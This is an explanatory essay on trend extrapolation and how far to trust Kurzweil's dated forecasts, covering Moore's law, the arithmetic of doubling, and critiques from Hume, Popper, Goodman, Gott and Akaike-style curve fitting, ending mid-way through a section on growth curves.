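# Trend extrapolation and trust in futurists' predictions

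## The argument that a calculated forecast deserves trust

Trend extrapolation means forecasting a quantity by fitting a curve to its past values and extending that curve. It suits things that engineers can measure year after year, such as the price of computing or the cost of reading DNA. Its best-known user among futurists is Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who built early machines for reading text aloud and recognising speech. He has made dated predictions about technology since the 1980s, and two of them have become famous. He predicts that a computer will pass a demanding Turing test by 2029, conversing by text so well that nobody can tell it from a person. He also predicts that people will merge with AI around 2045 and multiply their intelligence millions of times over, an event he calls the Singularity.

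Introducing Kurzweil on WNYC Studios, the radio host Brooke Gladstone said that nobody can simply dismiss him, because he is respected and some of his earlier predictions came true, but that nobody can easily accept his picture of the future either. Kurzweil defends his forecasts as calculations. In *The smartest (or the nuttiest) futurist on earth* (O'Keefe, 2007), he says his outlook is about math, not religion. On Science Friday, he recalled a Stanford conference where experts estimated on average that human-level AI was about a hundred years away, while he had said thirty. He answered "Because I have a graph" when the host, Ira Flatow, asked why he had got it right and they had not.

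This argument has some merit. A trend graph comes with a quantity, a record of its past values and a rate of change, so anyone who doubts the forecast can redo the calculation, whereas someone who doubts a prophecy has only the word of the person who vouches for it.

### The arithmetic of doubling

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by a constant percentage per unit of time, and its doubling time is how long it takes to double. Suppose a dollar buys one unit of computing today and the amount doubles every year. The dollar will buy 2 units after one year, 4 after two, 8 after three and 1,024 after ten. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by about a thousand, twenty by about a million and thirty by about a billion. If the amount grew by one unit a year instead, the dollar would buy 11 units after ten years.

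A quantity that starts at x₀ and has a doubling time T reaches x₀ · 2^(t/T) after t years. On an ordinary graph, the curve looks almost flat at first and then rises steeply. On a graph with a logarithmic vertical axis, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are equally spaced. Every doubling therefore takes up the same height, and exponential growth becomes a straight line that anyone can extend with a ruler.

The straight line also shows that an exponential curve has no particular part where it starts to steepen sharply. The quantity multiplies by the same factor every year, and the place where the curve seems to turn upward depends on how much of it is drawn. Kurzweil makes the common mistake of treating that place as real when he writes in his latest book that the world entered the sharply steepening part of the curve in the early 2020s.

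A forecaster calculates the waiting time for an event by multiplying the doubling time by the number of doublings between today's value and the target. If the target is wrong by a factor of ten, the date moves by 3.3 doublings, or a little over three years when the doubling time is one year. Kurzweil relies on this when he argues that errors of several orders of magnitude in his targets would shift his dates by relatively few years. An error in the doubling time is worse because it changes the whole waiting time in proportion. A thousandfold gain takes ten years if the quantity doubles every year, twenty if it doubles every two years and thirty if it doubles every three.

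### Kurzweil's chart

The most familiar trend of this type is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on the most cost-effective chip would double every year. In 1975 he revised the interval to 24 months. *The Moore's Law Update for 128 Years* (2024), a post by an investor at Future Ventures, notes that Moore never gave the popular figure of 18 months, which blends his two predictions. People also use the name loosely for any technology whose cost falls exponentially.

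Kurzweil measures progress in calculations per second per inflation-adjusted dollar rather than in transistor counts, because customers buy computation and a machine can be faster through better design as well as smaller parts. A record of a technology's cost or performance over time is called a performance curve. Kurzweil's unit also allows the curve to include machines built before the chip existed. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) plots 49 calculators and computers from the whole twentieth century, beginning with the electromechanical machines of the early US censuses and continuing through relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors to integrated circuits. Moore's law covers only the last of these five technologies. The curve bends upward even on a logarithmic scale. By Kurzweil's reading, computing per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two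 years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

Kurzweil explains the pattern by what he calls the law of accelerating returns. Engineers use each generation of tools to design the next, and people spend more on improving a technology as it becomes more useful, so progress accelerates. Any single technology eventually reaches its limits, and Kurzweil accepted that Moore's law would end no later than 2019. But he claims that another technology takes over each time, and that the successive S-shaped curves add up to continuing exponential growth.

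He also wrote the idea down as a small model, which the appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* repeats. Let V stand for computing power per unit of cost and W for the world's knowledge of how to build computers. The model makes two assumptions:

- Computing power is proportional to knowledge: V = c₁W.
- Knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to computing power: dW/dt = c₂V.

Together they give dW/dt = c₁c₂W, and a quantity that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially. To get the upward bend, Kurzweil adds spending on computation, N, which grows exponentially on its own, so that dW/dt = c₂NV. The growth rate then also rises exponentially, which makes W a double exponential.

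The 2001 essay contains a slip here. The solution Kurzweil printed has an exponent that grows with the square of time, so it grows much more slowly than a double exponential. The curve he fitted to the machines does have the right form, so the slip does not affect his dates. A more serious weakness is that nobody has measured W. Kurzweil took the numbers in his curve from the record of machines, so the model offers a possible explanation for that record but no separate evidence that the trend will continue.

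Kurzweil thinks other people expect much less progress than he does because they hold an "intuitive linear" view. Over a short period an exponential curve is nearly straight, so people assume the recent pace will continue. His favourite example is the Human Genome Project, a fifteen-year effort to read human DNA. He told O'Keefe that after seven years the project had covered 1% of the genome and critics dismissed it. At a steady pace the rest would have taken almost 700 more years, but output was doubling annually, and seven doublings turn 1% into 128%. *Ray Kurzweil reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (MIT News, 2025) reports that he made the same complaint at MIT in October 2025, telling his audience that people fail to appreciate that progress is accelerating.

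The two dates depend on assumptions beyond the chart. *Kurzweil, Ray*, an interview about the 2005 book on the management writer Tom Peters's website, sets out the steps. By 2020, he predicted, a thousand dollars would buy the computing capacity of a human brain, which he put at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Brain scanning, which he also took to be doubling in resolution every year, would yield working models of every brain region by the late 2020s. Software and hardware would both be ready by 2029, with the hardware by then a thousand times better than necessary. Machine intelligence would then keep growing more than a thousandfold each decade, and in 2045 it would be a billion times greater than all human intelligence.

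In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil presents a longer version of the chart, running from the first programmable computers in 1939 to 2023. Computing power per constant dollar rises from 0.000007 to about 135 billion calculations per second. That is an increase of roughly 20 quadrillion times, or 54 doublings in 84 years, with one doubling every nineteen months on average. He gives sixteen months as the current pace, which agrees with his statement that a dollar bought 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005. In a TED talk the same year, which The Singju Post transcribed, he added a new Nvidia chip at half a trillion calculations per second and raised the total increase to 75 quadrillion times.

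*The Moore's Law Update for 128 Years*, from December 2024, extends the record further back and finds a gain of 10²¹, equal to one doubling every 22 months. The dot at the top right of its chart is a prediction for a 2026 chip, not a measurement, though people read the chart as history. Kurzweil has not changed his dates, and he still held to both in September 2026, according to itmania.hu's Hungarian news report *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*.

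### What it means to take a forecast seriously

Someone who says Kurzweil deserves to be taken seriously may mean that his forecast is worth examining, that it has a substantial chance of being right, or that people should act on it. Each of these claims needs different support.

Calculation makes a forecast worth examining straight away. Because Kurzweil published his equations, a reader can find the error in them. Because he named his machines and his unit, other people can rebuild the chart from their own data. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* gathers independent series by the economist William Nordhaus and by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. Readers can also check the calculations without considering the forecaster's motives. Mitch Kapor, the software entrepreneur who bet Kurzweil $20,000 that no machine would reach the human level by 2029, told O'Keefe that a religious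 impulse drives the whole vision, whatever numbers Kurzweil presents, and that he is "very good at having a lot of curves that point up to the right." Kapor may be right about the impulse, but the curves would still need checking, because a religious motive doesn't make the calculations wrong.

A calculation gives no reason to believe a forecast beyond the reasons for believing its premises. If the premises are doubtful, the predicted date is doubtful too, however careful the arithmetic.

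Acting on a forecast also requires a probability and some idea of what is at stake and how long a decision can wait. Kurzweil has acted on his own chart for decades. In the talks collected in *Ray Kurzweil*, he describes tracking computing power to time the release of his inventions, which required the trend to hold for only a few years. *The Moore's Law Update for 128 Years* goes further and recommends another twenty years of the same trend as the best assumption for business planning. An essay in TCS Daily (2005) reasoned that share prices would jump if investors dropped their linear habits, and that worries about paying for Medicare would vanish if American output per person rose more than fivefold by 2025. Output rose far less than that. A government could have read the argument in 2005 without harm, but one that had budgeted for the fivefold rise would have been in trouble. Gloomy forecasts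 can move people too. After a conversation with Kurzweil, the computer scientist Bill Joy wrote a magazine cover story warning of nanotechnology running out of control.

### The four premises

Written out in full, the argument from a chart to a dated event has four premises:

1. The trend will continue until the date in question.
2. The forecaster has fitted the right curve to the past.
3. The forecaster knows how large the error is likely to be at this lead time (how far ahead the forecast looks), and the error is small enough to tolerate.
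4. The quantity on the chart settles whether the predicted event happens.

The argument needs all four premises to be true. If each were 80% likely and independent of the others, the chance that all four held would be 41%. That figure measures how much the argument supports the predicted date. The event could still happen on time in some way the chart does not cover.

Kurzweil bases his claim that the trend will continue on past shifts from one technology to the next and his explanation of why they happen. His forecast could still hold if Moore's law ended, provided something else kept making computation cheaper at the same rate.

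The choice of curve affects the forecast more than a glance at the chart suggests. In 2001 Kurzweil saw a line that bent upward, and in 2024 he described a roughly straight one. Other analysts get a straight line with a gentler slope. *Super-exponential versus exponential growth in compute price*, a post that sides with Kurzweil's plot, reports that sober analyses put the doubling time for computing per dollar at two to three years. Between 2023 and 2045, computing per dollar would grow by a factor of about 93,000 with a sixteen-month doubling time, about 2,000 with a two-year one, and about 160 with a three-year one. Part of the disagreement may arise because Kurzweil plots only the best price-performance anyone had achieved and leaves out thousands of ordinary machines.

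The 2001 essay qualifies its dates with "around" but gives no error range. Kurzweil published the 2045 date forty years in advance. To estimate how far off such a forecast might be, a reader would have needed a record of similar forecasts made over similar spans. A chart of past prices cannot provide that, even if it is smooth, because smoothness shows how closely the curve fits years the forecaster had already seen.

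The last premise links the chart to the predicted event, but the arithmetic does not establish that link. The vertical axis measures calculations per second per dollar, not whether a machine can understand a joke or pass a Turing test. Kurzweil concedes in his essay that hardware with enough capacity is necessary but not sufficient, so the 2029 date also needs a forecast about brain scanning and software. The economist John Quiggin noticed the same link in his review of the 2005 book, which Quiggin (2026) reprints in *The Singularity has been postponed*. The review describes the first half of Kurzweil's case as a claim about microelectronics and software together, then names Moore's law as the key to it.

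### Precision and accuracy

A calculated forecast also looks more trustworthy than a guess because it is more precise, and precision is easy to mistake for accuracy, which is how close the forecast comes to what happens. A formula can give a result to any number of decimal places, whether or not its premises are true.

Kurzweil's 2001 curve shows the difference well, because enough time has passed to test part of it. For the calculations per second that $1,000 buys in a given year, he fitted

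10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00).

The constants are given to two decimal places. Rounding 20.40 down to 20, a change of 2%, lowers the value for 2000 by a factor of 2.5, the value for 2023 by a factor of about 4.5 and the value for 2045 by a factor of 10. A small uncertainty in the fit therefore has a larger effect on forecasts for later years.

For 2023, the unrounded formula gives about 1.1 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second for $1,000. Kurzweil's later chart gives 135 billion per dollar for that year, or 1.35 × 10¹⁴ for $1,000, which is about 80 times less. *Halfway to the Singularity*, a critical essay, also puts the shortfall at two orders of magnitude, using Kurzweil's own data. The comparison is rough because the two figures use dollars of different years, and because the 2001 projection assumed a simple kind of calculation, typical of neural networks, that Kurzweil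 thought was at least 100 times cheaper than conventional calculation.

The error is smaller when measured in time, since the formula passes the 2023 level in 2017, only six years early. But the gap is growing. By 2023, the formula has computing per dollar doubling every eleven months, while Kurzweil now reports a doubling every sixteen months. If the sixteen-month pace holds until 2045, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁹ calculations per second that year, nearly 200,000 times less than the formula predicts.

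Kurzweil writes in the 2024 book that the world has stayed on schedule for the Singularity. The 2023 figure is within the range he gave in 2005 for a human brain, near the low end. It is about 1/150 of the single value he used in 2001, 2 × 10¹⁶.

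## Whether a past trend gives reason to expect its continuation

Computing per dollar kept rising after 2001, though more slowly than Kurzweil's formula predicted. Readers in 2001 could not have learned this from his chart, because it recorded only what had already happened. The first premise, that the trend will continue until the predicted date, therefore needs support from something other than the curve.

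### Hume's problem

In the eighteenth century, the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked what justifies expecting the future to resemble the past. People expect bread to nourish them tomorrow because it nourished them yesterday, which assumes that nature will go on behaving as it has. Logic doesn't guarantee this, since we can imagine without contradiction that bread stops nourishing anyone. Experience doesn't guarantee it either, because pointing out that nature has always been regular so far uses past regularity to predict future regularity, which is the step that needed defending. Hume concluded that the expectation comes from habit, not reasoning.

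Philosophers still disagree about how to answer Hume's problem of induction, but it gives no special reason to doubt a technology forecast. It applies equally to the prediction that the sun will rise tomorrow. A critic who rejects Kurzweil's chart on Hume's grounds would also have to reject an engineer's load calculation for a bridge. In practice everyone trusts some past regularities much more than others, so a critic of a technology forecast has to explain why the trend behind it is among the less trustworthy.

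### Popper on laws and trends

In *The Poverty of Historicism*, published as a book in 1957, the Austrian-born philosopher of science Karl Popper attacked the belief, held by Marxists, that history moves towards a fixed end according to laws. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* quotes his claim that nobody can predict the future course of human history, "for strictly logical reasons".

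Popper's main charge was that such thinkers confuse trends with laws. A law is universal, so we can use it to predict what will happen whenever certain conditions hold, while a trend is a fact about one stretch of history. In a passage that Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* reprints, Popper explains the difference with a thread. The law is that any thread of a certain structure breaks under more than one pound. If somebody hangs two pounds on such a thread, the law implies that it will break. With half a pound, the same law implies that the thread will hold. We can't use a trend in this way to predict what will happen when conditions change.

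Astronomers can predict eclipses decades ahead without adding an "if". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that they combine laws with knowledge of the conditions, which they can rely on because the solar system is isolated, stationary and repetitive. Kurzweil's prediction of 2045 has no "if" either, but it is about human society, which has none of these properties.

Popper accepted that trends exist and are useful to know about. He held that a trend persists only while the conditions behind it do, and that some of those conditions may be trends themselves. His example was Marx's trend towards the accumulation of means of production, which nobody should expect to continue in a rapidly shrinking population. He advised anyone studying a trend to keep trying to imagine conditions under which it would disappear. He thought historicists were bad at this, even though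 they accused others of lacking imagination. Kurzweil makes a similar accusation against "intuitive linear" thinkers. He predicted when Moore's law would end, but he is much less willing to imagine an end to the wider trend in computing.

Jordan (1963) points out in *Philosophy and Ideology* that the longer a forecast runs, the more likely it is that the conditions behind the trend will change or an opposing force will appear. He adds that a forecaster who knows several of these conditions can never be sure of having found them all.

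Another of Popper's arguments seems to threaten technology forecasts more directly. He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that no society can scientifically predict what it will know in the future, since anyone who could fully describe tomorrow's discovery would already have made it. Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* raises the question of what futurists like Kurzweil would think of this argument. Kurzweil could fairly reply that he forecasts the price of computation, not the inventions that lower it. An insurer can likewise forecast the number of house fires without knowing which houses will burn. Popper's argument is stronger against forecasts that depend on a particular discovery, such as how to build a working model of the brain.

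### What has kept Moore's law going

Popper's advice is easy to apply to Moore's law because engineers understand much of what has driven it.

The most direct cause is that components are shrinking. If a transistor becomes half as long and half as wide, four fit where one did before. If a silicon wafer still costs about the same to process, each transistor costs a quarter as much. Kurzweil adds that a smaller circuit also runs faster because electrons have less distance to travel. This shrinking has a physical limit, however. In 2001, he estimated that technology was shrinking by a factor of about 5.6 per decade in each dimension. At that rate, a feature 130 nanometres wide, typical of new chips that year, would become narrower than the gap between neighbouring silicon atoms before 2040.

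Manufacturers also learn by producing. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by about 20% each time the total number built doubled. Workers became quicker, and engineers removed faults from the design and the production line. Other industries show the same pattern with different percentages. If Q is the total number of units made so far and C₁ is the cost of the first, the cost of the next unit is roughly

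C = C₁ · Q^(−b),

where b measures how fast the industry learns. When Q grows exponentially with time, C falls exponentially with time, so a straight line on a logarithmic cost chart may be a by-product of growing sales. Suppose cost falls 20% per doubling and total production doubles every two years. Cost then halves about every six years. If sales slow so that production takes four years to double, cost takes about twelve years to halve, even though the industry learns as much from each doubling as before.

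Rising investment has also contributed, and Kurzweil's model includes this spending as N. Chip factories have become far more expensive, and customers have paid for them because people kept finding new uses for cheaper computing. But spending cannot outgrow the economy indefinitely. If an industry's spending starts at 1% of the economy and grows 30% a year while the economy grows 3% a year, it would equal the entire economy after about twenty years.

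The last cause is the forecast itself. Moore's forecast helped to bring about the progress it described, because the semiconductor industry planned around it. Kurzweil's essay mentions the opinion of Randy Isaac, then head of basic science at IBM, that Moore's law is just "a set of industry expectations and goals". Kurzweil thought something more profound lay behind it, but Isaac was describing a real mechanism. From the early 1990s until 2016, the industry published roadmaps that listed the feature sizes it wanted in future years and the equipment it would need to reach them. A new generation of chips requires machines, chemicals and design software from many different suppliers, and a supplier gains little by being ready before the others. Each supplier could see from the roadmap when to be ready. A chip maker that fell behind the timetable could expect to lose customers to its rivals.

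A self-fulfilling forecast can be very reliable while companies believe it and can afford to act on it. Its success is weaker evidence about other technologies, however, because most industries have no shared timetable. A timetable also cannot make a transistor work at a size that physics rules out. Companies can stop believing the forecast too, since each has less reason to hurry once it expects its rivals to be late.

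Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, describe a similar loop in AI. The companies that make the most aggressive forecasts are often the ones investing the most, and the largest technology firms together spend more than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure. This investment may help the forecasts come true, but it is weak independent evidence for them, especially as a company may invest only because it fears that a competitor will get there first.

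### Why a known cause is better evidence than a good fit

Two records can look the same on a chart but deserve very different amounts of trust. *'Empiricism!' as Anti-Epistemology* (Yudkowsky, 2024) opens a parable with a Ponzi scheme's spokesperson, who urges people to ignore "elaborate, abstract, theoretical predictions". A Ponzi scheme pays earlier investors with later investors' deposits, so its returns can be smoother than an honest fund's. Someone who only fits a curve to those returns will grow more confident every year until the collapse. But anyone who knows where the money comes from can calculate that a scheme that starts with 1,000 investors and has to double their number every year will need more people than there are on Earth after about 23 years.

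A forecaster who knows what causes a trend can also measure something besides the curve. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a May 2026 post by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, uses epidemics as an example. Early in an epidemic, cases grow exponentially, and the case count alone doesn't show when that growth will stop. A forecaster who also knows how fast the disease spreads, how likely patients are to recover and how many people can still catch it can estimate early on when growth will slow.

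When a cause of a trend weakens, the forecaster should change the forecast without waiting for the trend to slow. Suppose computing per dollar doubles every two years, or grows about 41% a year, with smaller components contributing 25% a year and better design 13% (1.25 × 1.13 ≈ 1.41). If components stop shrinking and nothing replaces that gain, growth falls to 13% a year and the doubling time rises to nearly six years. A fit to the past twenty years would barely change at first, because almost all its data would come from before the slowdown.

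An explanation for a trend needs its own evidence. People can look up factory costs, transistor sizes and production totals, unlike the stock of world knowledge in Kurzweil's model. An explanation invented after seeing the curve adds nothing to the fit unless it implies something else that people can check.

### Whether successors form one trend

Kurzweil expects new technologies to keep the trend going when existing ones reach their limits. His 2001 essay addresses the standard objection that exponential growth eventually stops, as when rabbits arrive in Australia and multiply until they run short of food and space. He replies that in computing a new technology had already taken over from an exhausted one "at least four times". He also names possible successors to the current technology, including three-dimensional silicon chips, carbon nanotubes, optical computing, DNA computing and quantum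 computing.

There is good reason to think these replacements were more than luck, because customers want calculations and don't care whether a vacuum tube or a transistor performs them. While that demand lasts, anyone who can compute more cheaply can make money, so researchers start looking for a successor before the old technology reaches its limits. Physicists at Bell Labs were already trying to replace the vacuum tube when they made the first transistor in 1947.

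But demand that funds the search for a successor technology doesn't guarantee that one exists or that anyone will pay enough to develop it. Alexander gives the airspeed record as an example. It rose through three or four generations of engine, from propellers to turbojets and beyond, until the last generation reached its limit at about 3,500 km/h. Nobody had enough economic or political reason to build the next one, so the record stands. Before the record stalled, an observer could have charted a series of successive technologies for aircraft much like Kurzweil's for computers.

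Four successful handovers are also a small sample. If each had only a 70% chance of success, all four would still succeed 24% of the time. A common rule of thumb from the mathematician Laplace starts by treating every possible success rate as equally likely. After four successes out of four, it gives a 5/6 (83%) chance that the fifth handover succeeds and a 5/7 (71%) chance that both the fifth and sixth do. These figures are probably too high, since Kurzweil chose computing partly because its past handovers had succeeded, and he decided in hindsight where one technology ended and the next began.

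A dated prediction also requires the next technology to arrive on time and improve fast enough. In Kurzweil's own data, the doubling time has varied between one and three years, so the succession of technologies has never guaranteed a particular rate. A ten-year wait for the next technology would delay his predicted dates by about ten years, even if progress then resumed at full speed.

The argument has not been tested much since 2001. Kurzweil expected the flat integrated circuit to be replaced by 2019, but the processors at the top of his 2024 chart are still integrated circuits. Their longer life supports extending the trend in chips, but it doesn't provide a fifth example of one technology taking over from another.

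Kurzweil looks to biology for wider support, claiming that all evolutionary processes accelerate. He traces this acceleration from the first cells through DNA and the human species to modern technology. But he also describes technology as a continuation of biological evolution, which makes the whole sequence a single process that has happened once. Popper objected to inferring a law from a single process. He argued that scientists must test a proposed law on new cases, and that even the most careful study of one caterpillar will not reveal that it will become a butterfly.

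The chain of successors is best understood as one trend with its own conditions. People must keep wanting more computation and paying for research, and a better device must be physically possible and within engineers' ability to build. Anyone can monitor the demand and the spending. But the four earlier replacements are little evidence about whether a better device is possible, because that depends on the specific candidates, such as nanotubes or optical chips.

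### The argument from age

A forecaster who knows nothing about the causes of a trend still knows how long it has lasted, and the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott devised a rule for estimating from this how much longer it will last. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000) recounts Gott's visit to the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. Gott reasoned that the timing of his visit was not special, so there was a 50% chance that it fell in the middle half of the Wall's life. In that case, the Wall would stand for another third to three times its current age, or about 2.7 to 24 more years. It came down 20 years later, in 1989. *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (Gott, 1993), published in *Nature*, presented the method and used it to estimate, with 95% confidence, that the human species will last between 0.2 and 8 million years in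 total.

The same reasoning gives a formula for trends. Suppose a trend is T years old and we are looking at it at a random moment in its life. The fraction of its life that has already passed is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The trend will last at least another t years if that fraction is no larger than T/(T + t). The chance of this is

P = T/(T + t).

Setting t equal to T gives 50%, so the median forecast is that a trend will continue for as long as it has already lasted. This is often called the Lindy rule. A 60-year-old trend has a 60/80, or 75%, chance of lasting another 20 years. For a 7-year-old trend, the chance is 7/27, or about 26%.

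In *Longevity of the human spaceflight program*, Gott (2007) restates the 95% version, in which the future lasts between 1/39 and 39 times as long as the past. Gott tested it on the 313 world leaders in power on the day his *Nature* paper appeared and reported a success rate of 94.55%. That is close to 95%, but the range is too wide to be of much use for planning. For a 7-year-old trend, it runs from nine weeks to 273 years.

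The physicist Carlton Caves argued that the rule has a hidden assumption. It is reasonable to treat the fraction of something's lifetime that has already passed as random if you find it in progress and have no idea how old it is. Once you learn that it is T years old, you should instead take what you already believed about how long such things last, discard the lifetimes shorter than T and rescale the rest. Caves showed that this leads to Gott's formula only if the thing has no typical lifespan, which means that its yearly risk of ending must be 1 divided by its age. That risk is about 1.7% for a 60-year-old trend and 14% for a 7-year-old one.

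Many things do have a typical lifespan. For a woman on her fiftieth birthday, Gott's formula gives a one-in-two chance of living past 100 and a one-in-three chance of living past 150. To make the point, Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department. Six were over ten years old, and he offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour, that it would not live to twice its age.

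Each new generation of transistors is closer to the atomic limit on their size, so the risk that they will stop shrinking rises as the trend ages. Under Gott's formula, that risk would fall with age. The formula may be better suited to a trend that depends mainly on continuing demand.

The answer also depends on when the trend began, and forecasters can choose among several starting points.

| Trend, as of 2026 | Start | Age | Chance of 20 more years |
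|---|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar, on Kurzweil's 2024 chart | 1939 | 87 | 81% |
| Transistors per chip | 1965 | 61 | 75% |
| Computing used to train leading AI models, as Sarma and colleagues date it | 2010 | 16 | 44% |
| The "scaling era" in AI, as Astral Codex Ten dates it | 2019 | 7 | 26% |

Someone forecasting AI could defend any of these rows, and also has to decide what counts as an ending. If a change of pace counts, a trend that sped up two years ago is only two years old, and its chance of keeping the new pace for another 20 years is 9%. Sampling is also a problem, because people don't come across trends at random moments. They notice a trend when it has become striking, and they ignore the many that ended early.

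Astral Codex Ten uses the rule more cautiously than Gott did. Alexander says the best way to predict how long a trend will last is to understand the process behind it, and he recommends the Lindy rule only for "conditions of true ignorance". He asks readers to imagine two geysers, one marked as having last erupted ten minutes ago and the other 100,000 years ago. Even without knowing anything about geysers, most people would expect the first to erupt much sooner. He then applies the rule to AI and gets a median of seven more years of rapid improvement, with a 22% chance (2/9) that the improvement ends within two years.

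Alexander uses these numbers to challenge people who are sure that AI will soon level off. He thinks they should either present a model of AI progress or explain why they aren't using the default. The challenge is fair, but it also applies to confident forecasts of continued growth. On the same assumptions, the trend has a 70% chance of lasting until 2029 but only a 27% chance of lasting until 2045. Forecasters also have specific evidence about AI, which is more useful than the trend's age for predicting the next few years. For example, Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that language models will have used up the supply of high-quality public text written by people at some point between 2026 and 2032. Alexander notes that researchers keep finding ways around such shortages, though nobody knows how long they can continue to do so.

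### Empiricists and extrapolators

In early 2026 there was a public argument about how long AI progress would continue. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, based on how long they take skilled humans. Sarma and colleagues report that this length, called the METR time horizon, doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania then released a preprint arguing that the curve was S-shaped and about to flatten. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), the same day OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models that kept to the exponential trend.

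The essay calls this kind of mistake "exponential blindness". Alexander puts the preprint at the top of a list of plateaus predicted too early. His other examples are the United Nations' repeated projections that falling birth rates would level off, and repeated official energy forecasts that the growth of solar power would stall.

Broadly, extrapolators plan for where the trend is heading, while empiricists give more weight to what AI systems have already done and want more evidence before relying on the trend. The extrapolators are right that nobody can avoid extrapolating. A person who expects AI to stay roughly as it is has extrapolated a flat trend, which needs a cause as much as a rising one does. They are also right that "all exponentials end" doesn't help predict when, since it was as true of computing in 1965 as it is now. And waiting for certainty can be harmful, which the essay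 illustrates by comparing AI to a tsunami that people on the beach don't take seriously until it is close.

The empiricists have a good case about longer forecasts. Sarma and colleagues note that trend extrapolation rests on observable data and that several independent trends can be checked against one another, but they also point out that the method assumes continuity and cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau. A plateau may still come, since the new models showed only that one team had placed it too early, and they extended the record by months, not decades. Alexander's list is one-sided because it contains only forecasters who expected a trend to level off too soon. He admits that it is easy to make fun of people who extend trends too far.

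The two sides disagree much less once they say how far ahead they are looking. Alexander reports that forecasters who study AI closely think developers can keep scaling up at the present rate for another few years by building more data centres. An outsider can check much of that now by looking at construction sites, chip orders and company budgets, but can't yet check a forecast for 2045 this way.

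## Choosing which curve to extend

Even if the first premise holds and the trend continues, the second can fail because the forecaster fitted the wrong curve to the past and extended it to a wrong prediction, as Kurzweil did in 2001.

### Why data alone can't pick the curve

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the American philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to show that past observations never support just one prediction. Something is grue if it is green and somebody examines it before a chosen date, such as the start of 2030, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, so each is also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the record equally well, but the second implies that emeralds dug up in 2030 will be blue.

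Everyone expects those emeralds to be green, but it is hard to say why. Goodman argued that whether a word's definition mentions a date depends on which words we start with, so we can't reject "grue" on that ground. Suppose "bleen" means blue if examined before 2030 and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as grue if examined before 2030 and bleen otherwise, so for them the definition of "green" would mention a date. Goodman's own answer was that we trust words like "green" because people have long used them in successful predictions. Hume had asked why the future should resemble the past at all. Goodman's puzzle remains even for someone who is sure that it will, because they still have to decide in what respect.

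The same thing happens with numbers. Suppose a quantity measures 1, 2, 4 and 8 in years 0 to 3. The formula 2^t fits these values exactly and predicts 16 for year 4. The formula

1 + t + t(t − 1)/2 + t(t − 1)(t − 2)/6

also fits them exactly, and it predicts 15. By year 10 the two formulas give 1,024 and 176. Infinitely many other curves pass through the same four points, and some of them turn downward in year 4.

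Most people would choose the doubling formula because it is simpler. In 1994 the philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober explained why simplicity can help a forecaster even if nature isn't simple. Real measurements contain errors. A curve with many adjustable constants can bend towards every point, including the part of each point that is only error, and that part won't repeat itself. Such a curve fits the old data better and predicts new data worse. Forster and Sober relied on a theorem by the Japanese statistician Hirotugu Akaike, which says how large the penalty for each extra constant should be. It leads to a score,

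AIC = 2k − 2 log L,

where k is the number of adjustable constants and L is the probability that the fitted curve assigns to the data. Lower scores are better, so an extra constant is worth having only if it raises log L by more than 1.

Akaike's theorem justifies a preference for simpler curves, but it is of limited use for forecasting. It concerns the prediction of new data that arise in the same way as the old data, such as a second set of measurements of the same years, whereas a forecaster wants to know about years outside that range. The score also can't be used to choose between two curves that have the same number of constants and fit the data equally well.

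A hindcast is a tougher test. The forecaster applies a method to only the data up to a past date and checks its forecast against what followed. In the example, a measurement of 16 in year 4 would rule out the second formula. But a hindcast only tests a curve over years that have already passed. Holding back a few emeralds from 2020 can't separate green from grue, and a growth curve that bends in 2030 passes every test anyone can run before then. To argue that a curve will or won't bend later, a forecaster needs to know something about what produces it.

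### Three ways to grow

Most arguments about technology trends are about three curves. In the equations below, x is the quantity, dx/dt is how fast it grows, and r and c are constants.

| Curve | Growth rule | Value at time t | Percentage growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | dx/dt = rx | x = x₀e^(rt) | Constant |
| Logistic | dx/dt = rx(1 − x/K) | x = K/(1 + e^(−r(t − m))) | Falls towards zero as x nears the ceiling K |
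| Hyperbolic | dx/dt = cx² | x = 1/(c(T − t)) | Rises with x, without limit, as t nears T |

The logistic rule is the exponential rule with an extra term that slows growth. Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this term starts out very small and eventually dominates. The curve is steepest at its inflection point, time m, when x is half of K.

On a hyperbola, each doubling takes half the time remaining before T. If T is 64 years away, the quantity doubles in 32 years, then 16, then 8, so infinitely many doublings fit into the 64 years. Any power of x above 1 in the growth rule has a similar effect.

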